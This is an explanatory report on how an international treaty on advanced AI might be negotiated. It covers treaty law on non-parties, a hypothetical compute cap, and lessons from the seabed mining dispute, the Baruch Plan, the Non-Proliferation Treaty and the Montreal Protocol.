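# Negotiating an international treaty on advanced AI: timing, the influence of first drafters, and states and firms that do not sign

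## How treaties are drafted, when they bind, and whom they bind

An international treaty on advanced AI would be a written agreement in which states accept legal duties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits what developers of these models may train or release. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023 and found several already written in the style of multilateral treaties. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which they call the first legally binding international treaty on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit what developers may build.

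Governments have mostly produced declarations and promises of further talks, and none of the texts described here creates a legal duty for anyone. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, had wanted to open negotiations on a rule book. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. The same month, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risk. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX) reports that President Macron of France told the summit that 18 heads of state and government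 and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement of principles.

### From first text to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the rules on treaties. States adopted it on 23 May 1969, it took effect on 27 January 1980, and it has 119 parties. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, though the State Department treats many of its rules as binding. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers most uses of the oceans, illustrates the stages of making a treaty.

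Treaty negotiators work from a draft proposed by one delegation, a group of delegations or the chair of the talks. The other delegations then suggest changes. Where they disagree, the drafters put square brackets around the disputed words, often with rival versions side by side. Much of the remaining work is agreeing on wording so that the brackets can be removed. At the law of the sea conference, which opened in 1973, the committee chairs issued the first single text in 1975.

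Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many UN bodies prefer consensus, which lets any state block a decision. The law of the sea conference sought consensus until the end, then adopted its text by 130 votes to 4 on 30 April 1982, with Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela voting against.

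Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. The convention opened for signature on 10 December 1982, and a state that signs a treaty in this way becomes a signatory, which means it endorses the text and undertakes to consider joining. To join, it must then ratify the treaty, usually after approval at home (in the United States, by two thirds of the Senate). A state that did not sign can accede later, in one step, with the same effect as signing and ratifying. Once the treaty is in force, the states that have ratified or acceded are its parties. All other states are non-parties, or outsiders, including signatories that never ratified and former parties that withdrew.

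A treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force. This usually depends on a participation threshold, the number or kind of members the treaty must have first. The Law of the Sea Convention required 60 ratifications and a further twelve months, and it took effect on 16 November 1994, almost twelve years after it opened for signature. A treaty with a low threshold can take effect without the states that matter most, but requiring those states by name gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states, and thirty years later it is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it.

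Delays like these are a problem for rules about AI, which may need frequent revision. Scholefield and colleagues report one draft under which the parties would meet at least once a year to revise its technical limit, and one proposal to revise such limits every couple of months. Negotiators have two partial remedies. The first is Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, which allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the text provides for this or the negotiating states agree. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it. The second is a framework convention, in which states accept broad duties first and fill in the detail later through additional agreements called protocols. States may never agree on that detail, so the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos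 advise listing the protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them.

A state can limit its obligations by making a reservation or end them by withdrawing. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would contradict the treaty's object and purpose. A state normally withdraws under a clause in the treaty that sets a notice period, which is one year in the Law of the Sea Convention. That convention also forbids almost all reservations, so a government that dislikes one part has to accept all of it or not join.

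### The law on outsiders

Articles 34 to 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* cover third states, meaning states that are not party to a treaty. Article 34 sets the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A scholarly commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, derives this rule from the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute.

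Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has not joined a treaty takes on a duty under it if the parties intended to create that duty for it and it expressly accepts in writing. If the treaty offers it a right instead, its agreement is presumed under Article 36 unless it indicates otherwise. A state that signs a treaty takes on a small duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while its ratification is pending. It can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in May 2002 with a letter about the statute of the International Criminal Court.

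Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind states that have not signed the treaty if it becomes customary international law, and this possibility worries reluctant governments most. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and accept it as law. A state that openly opposes the rule while it is forming, and keeps opposing it, is exempt as a "persistent objector". A state that objects only after the rule has settled is bound, and no objection exempts a state from the most basic prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery. Apart from treaties and custom, little else binds states except some UN Security Council resolutions, which bind all UN members.

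### The United States and the seabed

American policy on the Law of the Sea Convention shows how selectively a state outside a treaty can use these rules. Part XI of the convention puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. In a statement of 10 March 1983, President Reagan said the United States would not sign because of "several major problems" in the mining provisions (Reagan Library, 1983). The *Statement by Expert Panel* (1987) summarises his policy as accepting the convention's rules as customary law on everything except deep seabed mining.

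That is still the legal position, but the United States now acts on it. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) told officials to speed up licences and permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 US statute. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company can apply for exploration and commercial recovery together. When commenters objected that this defied the convention, NOAA replied in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the United States regards the provisions on traditional uses of the oceans as customary law binding on all states, but not Part XI or the 1994 agreement that modified it. On this view, seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for the interests of other states.

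NOAA denies that Part XI ever became customary law. This goes further than the persistent objector argument, which concedes that a customary rule exists but claims an exemption from it. If a court disagreed with NOAA, the United States would presumably fall back on its record of objection since 1982.

Opponents of unilateral mining can point to the convention's wide membership. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, count 172 parties (171 countries and the European Union) and report that the Seabed Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute the legal basis for such mining. Wide membership alone does not settle whether the convention's rules bind non-parties, because when nearly every state has joined a treaty, it is hard to tell whether they follow a rule because they think it binds everyone or only because they signed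 up to it.

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, instead separates the convention's bargain over who may mine from its duties on pollution. He argues that three of the pollution duties bind the United States as customary law: to prevent harm, to exercise due diligence and to assess environmental impact beforehand. His evidence includes American practice and the country's obligations under a 1958 treaty. Article 209(2), a more specific provision, does not bind the United States, though he thinks it helps show what due diligence requires. This is one scholar's argument and no court has ruled on it, but it fits a common pattern in which general duties bind states outside a treaty more easily than detailed ones do.

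The Metals Company has tried to use this gap, although it is a Canadian firm and Canada is a party to the convention. The day after NOAA issued its rule, the firm's American subsidiary applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. The firm set up that subsidiary because the US statute is open only to US citizens and US corporations. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that the area partly overlaps with areas where the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold contracts from the Seabed Authority.

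The company's permits are not yet settled. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 over NOAA's certification of its exploration application. *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, describes the certification as the first since President Trump took office. Mathlouthi writes that the United States has begun to license commercial recovery, but Alberts and Alegría treat the recovery permits as still awaiting approval, and the company expects the process to run into early 2027.

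### A cap on training compute

Most AI drafts would regulate by compute, the computing power used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP unless an international body grants a licence, and suppose it has entered into force. (The campaign group PauseAI has proposed that figure as a threshold.)

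| Position of the state | What the state owes | What a firm based there owes |
|---|---|---|
| Party | It must enforce the cap, and cannot plead its own law as an excuse for failing to | Obedience to the national law that carries out the cap |
| Signed, not ratified | No cap, but it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose | Nothing new, unless the state legislates anyway |
| Never signed | Nothing, unless it accepts in writing or the rule becomes custom | Nothing at home |

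Treaties bind states, which apply them to firms through national law. If a party never passes the law, it has broken the treaty, but a firm that ignores the treaty's rules has usually broken no law. Courts in some countries, however, can apply a precise treaty rule directly. National law can apply to a firm because of its location as well as its nationality, so a company from a state that never signed would still be subject to the cap if it rented a data centre in a party's territory. A company from a party could try to avoid the cap by training through a subsidiary in a non-party state, much as The Metals Company did with its mining application, unless its home state's law also covered the subsidiary.

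The signatory's position is the least clear. A government that paid for a run of 10^27 FLOP to secure a lead before ratifying would have trouble reconciling that with Article 18. An ordinary commercial run slightly over the cap probably would not breach it. Custom seems unlikely to bind a state that never signed to a number that the parties expect to keep revising. A general duty to assess dangerous training runs in advance has a better chance of binding that state, for the same reason that Mathlouthi's impact assessments do.

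In the short run, the state that never signed benefits most. If the cap lowers the risk of a disaster that would cross borders, that state shares the protection while its own firms carry on training. Every government can see the advantage of being a free rider, so a treaty that all of them would prefer to no treaty may still fail to attract members. The problem is worse for AI than for most pollutants, because one developer training far above the cap might undo the protection altogether, while one small country that keeps polluting adds only a little to the total. The outsider's AI firms also gain on their rivals for as long as the parties hold back.

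Treaty designers can delay all duties until enough states have joined, and economists have modelled the point at which joining becomes worthwhile. Designers can also put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme in which states certified as meeting international standards would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Macron similarly argued in his message to the Barbados summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles.

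### Timing and the first text

Early talks may be easier because few governments or firms yet have an industry or an arsenal to defend, but the prospect of future gains can still keep a state out of a treaty. Ahead of the Geneva meeting, Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups called for rules on AI weapons before they become too common to regulate easily, the Los Angeles Times reported. Yet the prospect of seabed minerals kept the United States out of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, although nobody was mining the seabed commercially then and nobody is now.

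The opposing view is that early negotiators know too little. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found shared scientific understanding to be a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. For AI, that understanding looks thin. People proposing compute thresholds broadly agree that a threshold is a good idea, but the lowest thresholds in the proposals reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Other researchers in the same review think treaties are infeasible for now, whatever the state of the science, because states compete and ratification is slow. They would build up voluntary norms first.

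The value of drafting first is also disputed. Whoever proposes the first text chooses the definitions and the list of topics, and everyone else has to work to change them. Formal models of bargaining give some support to the idea that this is an advantage. But a first text can also be rewritten. The 1994 agreement on Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea changed the mining rules to meet the objections of industrial states, months before the convention took effect. The drafters of the 1982 text lost much of what they had won, and the United States signed the new agreement but has ratified neither it nor the convention.

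In a negotiation, first-mover advantage means this kind of influence, gained by proposing the first text or forming the first coalition. In discussions of an AI race, it usually means building the technology first, and a state can have one without the other. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Activists blamed the weaker outcome on Russia and the United States, both leading developers of those weapons.

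## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States, the only country that had built atomic bombs, proposed the first text for controlling them, the Baruch Plan. It never became a treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft with the narrower aim of stopping more states from getting nuclear weapons. That draft became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which about 190 states have joined. Of the states with nuclear weapons, three never joined and a fourth, North Korea, says it has left.

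### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created a month later. To prepare an American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its under secretary, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the plan, and the committee completed its report in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, describes the report as the most detailed American proposal of the period.

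The consultants assumed that inspections would not be enough, so they proposed to take dangerous work away from national governments. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every uranium mine and every plant that made material for bombs, and would run its own reactors and laboratories. States could still build power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. People then believed this was possible, but no such process exists. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed no single state would end up with most of them. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last, and the report gave no date for it to stop making more bombs.

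President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch wanted to shape it as well. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had not mentioned punishment. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says this omission was deliberate, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. He also left most mining and refining to private companies, under licence or inspection.

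His other major change was to require the Soviet Union to accept a survey of its atomic resources as a first step, while the United States gave up nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that Moscow had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium. The plan required Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after the survey and lost little.

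Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think the Soviet Union did not expect the United States to accept and made the proposal mainly for propaganda.

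The Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn, after American delegates attacked it for lacking any international control. In November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to add special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Soviets kept the veto in their position, and neither side gave way on the order of disarmament. At the end of December ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

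The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. One later US war plan still assumed that the American monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956.

### Why the plan failed

Critics of the Baruch Plan blame its terms for its failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *Pravda* asked at the time why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Baruch's stand on the veto made agreement even harder, for little gain. As the columnist Walter Lippmann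 and others pointed out, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and other states could go to war with or without a vote. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

Better drafting could have removed the quarrel over the veto more easily than the problem of the order of disarmament, since even the original Acheson-Lilienthal report let the United States keep its bombs until the end. That problem came from the timing, because while only one side had the bomb, any sequence of steps left somebody exposed for a while. The monopoly also made American officials complacent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), thought Soviet industry was too backward to come close to matching it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power, nuclear and conventional,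 would have made a bargain easier to find. The two sides reached something like nuclear equality only through the arms race that the plan was supposed to prevent.

The best evidence that no text would have worked is the Soviet position. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, uses cables from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* to show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely. He adds that their attention does not prove they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Stalin also firmly opposed foreign inspectors, and he had a military reason, since American bombers could have used a list of Soviet atomic plants to find targets.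 Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to their country's survival.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. The chronology supports this, though they admit historians have written much less about Soviet policy than American policy. Gromyko's remark is also a late recollection. Vladislav Zubok, a historian they cite, speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. On balance, a fairer plan would probably have failed in 1946 too. Drafting first won Baruch ten of twelve votes but gave him no leverage over the Soviet government, whose consent he needed.

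### From the Irish resolution to a joint draft

In the late 1950s Ireland began to campaign for a more modest rule. On 4 December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for a treaty. States with nuclear weapons would agree not to hand over control of them or help others make them, and states without them would agree not to make or acquire them. The resolution did not ask the existing nuclear powers to disarm.

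By then both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, that eight more states, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that costs might then fall by a factor of two to five. China, also on his list, tested a bomb in October 1964. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread.

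The United States submitted a draft non-proliferation treaty on 17 August 1965 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which it chaired jointly with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered its own draft the next month. The main dispute was over American plans to share nuclear weapons with allies, above all West Germany. By the end of 1966 the two governments had largely settled on a ban on transferring weapons or control over them. That ended the idea of a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, but American bombs could stay on allied soil as long as Americans controlled them.

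Agreement on inspection took longer. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, to check everyone. West European governments wanted to keep the inspectors of Euratom, their own atomic energy community. *Nuclear Treaty* (1967), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported in June that Washington and Moscow would go ahead without a verification clause and keep working on one. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts in which Article III, on inspection, was blank.

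In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Johnson (1967) presented the unequal bargain as a necessity. He said the issue was no longer "whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not" but whether nations would stop the situation from getting worse. Both governments then looked for support. In a circular, the State Department told American embassies in much of the world to ask their host governments to back the text.

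The American and Soviet co-chairmen could also avoid the committee's consensus rule. The Soviet co-chairman told his American counterpart at a lunch on 26 August that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, according to a note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. In 1968 the co-chairmen took their text to the General Assembly, where no single state could block it.

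### What the other states changed

The other governments had about nine months to change the joint draft, and most of what they gained was in place by March 1968.

| Subject and final article | Joint draft, August 1967 | Final text, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Core bans (I and II) | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer weapons; other parties may not make or acquire them | Unchanged |
| Inspection (III) | Blank | IAEA safeguards, required only of parties without nuclear weapons |
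| Peaceful use (IV) | A right to develop nuclear energy | The same right, plus a duty to help exchange equipment, materials and information |
| Peaceful explosions (V) | Preamble only | Parties without weapons share the benefits at low cost |
| Disarmament (VI) | Preamble only | A duty on all parties to negotiate in good faith |
| Regional nuclear-free zones (VII) | Preamble only | An article confirming the right to create them |
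| Review (VIII) | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |
| Definition of a nuclear-weapon state (IX) | A state that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 | Unchanged |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extension |
| Withdrawal (X) | Three months' notice | Unchanged |

Mexico played a large part in these changes. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* credits the Mexican ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, with the first drafts of the articles on disarmament and regional zones, and Sweden with the explicit reference to "nuclear disarmament" in Article VI. Mexico pressed for further amendments in the General Assembly. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that American diplomats tried to prevent these late changes and only partly succeeded.

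Allies could influence the text more easily. The State Department sent possible amendments, including a new version of Article IV, by telegram to NATO capitals and Tokyo. The limit on the treaty's duration came from Italy, West Germany and other West European states. According to the Acronym Institute, they did not want to be bound permanently if others went on to build nuclear weapons.

The drafters nevertheless kept what mattered most to them. The core bans survived word for word, the cut-off date limited the group of recognised nuclear powers to five, and those five accepted no compulsory inspection. The concessions on disarmament and trade set no deadlines or quantities, and may have been easy to make. *Editor notes selected key documents from UK state papers*, a collection of British diplomatic papers, remarks on how little concern negotiators showed over Articles IV and VI, which later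 became the subject of bitter disputes. The 25-year limit was a firmer concession because it forced the parties to decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

The General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The roll call held by the IAEA lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as the opponents. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but never signed. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. This participation threshold named only three nuclear powers, all of which wanted the treaty. If it had also named France and China, the treaty would not have entered into force until 1992.

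### Reaching the states outside

France and China stayed out of the treaty for more than twenty years, and both joined in 1992. They could keep their weapons because they qualified as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty's cut-off date. India, Israel and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it, but they could join only by giving them up. India has always objected to the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and all others, so it would have a strong claim to be a persistent objector if anyone argued that the ban had become customary law.

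North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. In 1968 a State Department analyst had warned, in a document now in the National Security Archive, that a state could legally develop most of what it needed while a party to the treaty, then leave and build a weapon quickly. North Korea's route was not entirely legal, because inspectors had caught it breaking the rules before it left, but the exit clause still gave it a way to leave.

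The first serious attempt to reach states outside the NPT was a response to India's nuclear test in May 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the next year, and in 1978 the group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common rules on what its members would sell and on what conditions. France was a founding member although it was not a party to the NPT, because membership depended on being a supplier.

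Supplier controls can influence states outside the NPT because those states need imports. A state that has not signed has no duties under the treaty, but it cannot buy a reactor or fuel from a member unless it accepts inspections. At first these covered only the items sold. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group required buyers that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states to place all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. India refused and lost access to most foreign reactors and uranium. This slowed its power industry, but it kept making bombs using its own facilities and tested again in 1998.

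In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 condition. In return, India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters said this brought a large outsider partly into the system. Critics answered that India had gained much of the trade promised to parties to the treaty while keeping its weapons, and that this gave other states less reason to stay in. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, but it decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. The doubters, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, yielded to American pressure. Pakistan has received no similar exemption.

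Export rules among governments also missed private smugglers. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through companies in countries with weak controls. After the network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members. The resolution requires states to refuse support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make such activity a crime, secure dangerous materials and control exports.

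Resolution 1540 thus binds India, Israel and Pakistan without requiring them to sign a treaty. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for it. Pakistan could accept the resolution because it covers terrorists and traffickers and does not require any government to give up its own weapons. Several states complained that the Council's fifteen members were making general law for everyone else. Compliance is uneven because each state writes its own legislation and some lack the officials to enforce it.

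The Security Council can go further against a single country. Resolution 1718, passed in October 2006, ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and follow the rules that bind NPT parties, but North Korea is still building them. Any permanent member can veto such an order, so the Council cannot impose one on the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France or a state that one of them chooses to protect.

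### How far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers who favour binding AI rules often start from the NPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it, with the chemical weapons treaty, among the strongest precedents for enforceable duties backed by inspection. Many proposals include an AI body like the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) follows the NPT in leaving inspection details to be settled outside the treaty text.

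The comparison is most useful for understanding the politics between leading states. If one country proposed to freeze AI while it was ahead, its rival would have reason to see the proposal as another Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson and doubt that the major powers will accept a multilateral agreement until they share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Zaidi and Dafoe raise the further difficulty that negotiators in 1946 knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas the danger from advanced AI remains more theoretical.

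Nuclear weapons and advanced AI differ in the number and kind of actors involved. In 1967 five governments had nuclear weapons and owned the programmes that made them, so two governments could write rules that covered most of the problem. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Resolution 1540 is a closer model than the NPT in this respect, since it requires governments to prohibit certain activities by private parties.

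Violations are also harder to detect for AI than for nuclear weapons, though how much harder depends on what inspectors look for. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test of 1949 within days, whereas a training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Computing hardware is physical and comes from few suppliers, which is why Scholefield and colleagues report support for regulating it. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if states concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nobody can recall a trained model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) have been copied and released.

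Unlike nuclear limits, a limit on compute would also become less restrictive over time. The IAEA has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, so a fixed cap would permit more capable models every year.

AI's commercial value may be the largest obstacle to a treaty. In the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth, and few places used it, whereas AI is already a major industry. The NPT could offer reactors to states that gave up bombs because inspectors can monitor the steps that lead from reactors to bombs, such as enriching uranium. With general-purpose AI, the model a company sells may be the one that a treaty needs to restrict. Supplier controls on chips would therefore cost both buyer and seller more than controls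 on reactor parts did, and the exemption for India shows that exporters may waive controls when a large customer is at stake.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI has a threshold comparable to a first bomb. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old one transforms its position, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. If they are right, no cut-off like the NPT's date of 1 January 1967 could sort states into two groups for long. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against superintelligence, rests on the opposite view, that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view AI does have a threshold, but states would have to agree on it before anyone crossed it, whereas the NPT's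 drafters set theirs after five states already had nuclear weapons.

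## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits on countries that stayed out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union), including every member of the United Nations. From the start, the treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined and gave poorer countries more time to comply. In 1990 its parties also agreed to pay those poorer countries' costs. Researchers still disagree about how much each of these measures mattered.

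### Research first, limits later

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam, could damage the ozone layer. Treaty talks opened in Stockholm in January 1982, and the Nordic countries supplied early drafts. The Nordic countries, the United States and Canada pressed for a ban on CFCs in sprays, which most of them had already imposed at home. The European Community instead wanted a ceiling on production capacity, which its producers could easily accept because they had capacity to spare.

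Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, commits its parties to research and cooperation but does not limit any chemical. By the time it took effect on 22 September 1988, governments had already negotiated the limits separately, as a protocol to the convention.

Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In December 1986 the United States proposed to freeze CFC production and then cut it by up to 95 per cent, with regular reviews and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. The European Community wanted much smaller cuts. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which opened for signature on 16 September 1987, required a cut to 50 per cent of 1986 levels. Scientists had not yet established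 that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

The parties soon went further than the first American text. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The United States did not get the numbers it wanted in 1987 but got them within three years, partly because the treaty kept the structure it had proposed, with built-in reviews. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, an entry in a database of trade treaties, reports five amendments in all.

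Amendments are slow because each one binds only the states that ratify it. The protocol also allows "adjustments", which tighten the timetable for a chemical it already controls. An adjustment binds every party about six months after notice, and the parties can pass one by a qualified majority if they fail to reach consensus. The economist Scott Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the parties had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times by 1998.

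### The terms for members and outsiders

Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. Enough of them had ratified by then. The rule did not require any particular country to ratify, so a government could block the treaty alone only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption.

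Article 4 dealt with trade. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original wording, which set out four restrictions in rising order of difficulty.

| Trade with outsiders | Rule in the 1987 text | What the parties did |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chemicals from them | Ban within a year of entry into force | Ban applied from 1990 |
| Selling the chemicals to them | Developing parties had to stop in 1993 | Extended the ban to all parties |
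| Buying products that contain the chemicals | List the products within three years, then ban them | Listed refrigerators, car air conditioners and other goods in 1991 |
| Buying products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decide within five years whether a ban was feasible | Dropped it as impracticable |

Rich parties at first faced a different rule on exports. The protocol limits both production and consumption, and counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, under Article 3 as printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). Every tonne sold to a non-party would therefore have used up part of the seller's own allowance.

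These rules also protected the members from leakage. If only some countries limit CFCs, factories can move to the others and export back to the members, so world production falls less than the treaty promises. The rules removed the reason to move by blocking those imports.

Members could trade with a country that had not joined if a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, keeps this exemption and extends the trade bans to each group of chemicals that later amendments added. It also treats a party that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical, so a government cannot accept only the easy limits and keep full trading rights in the other chemicals.

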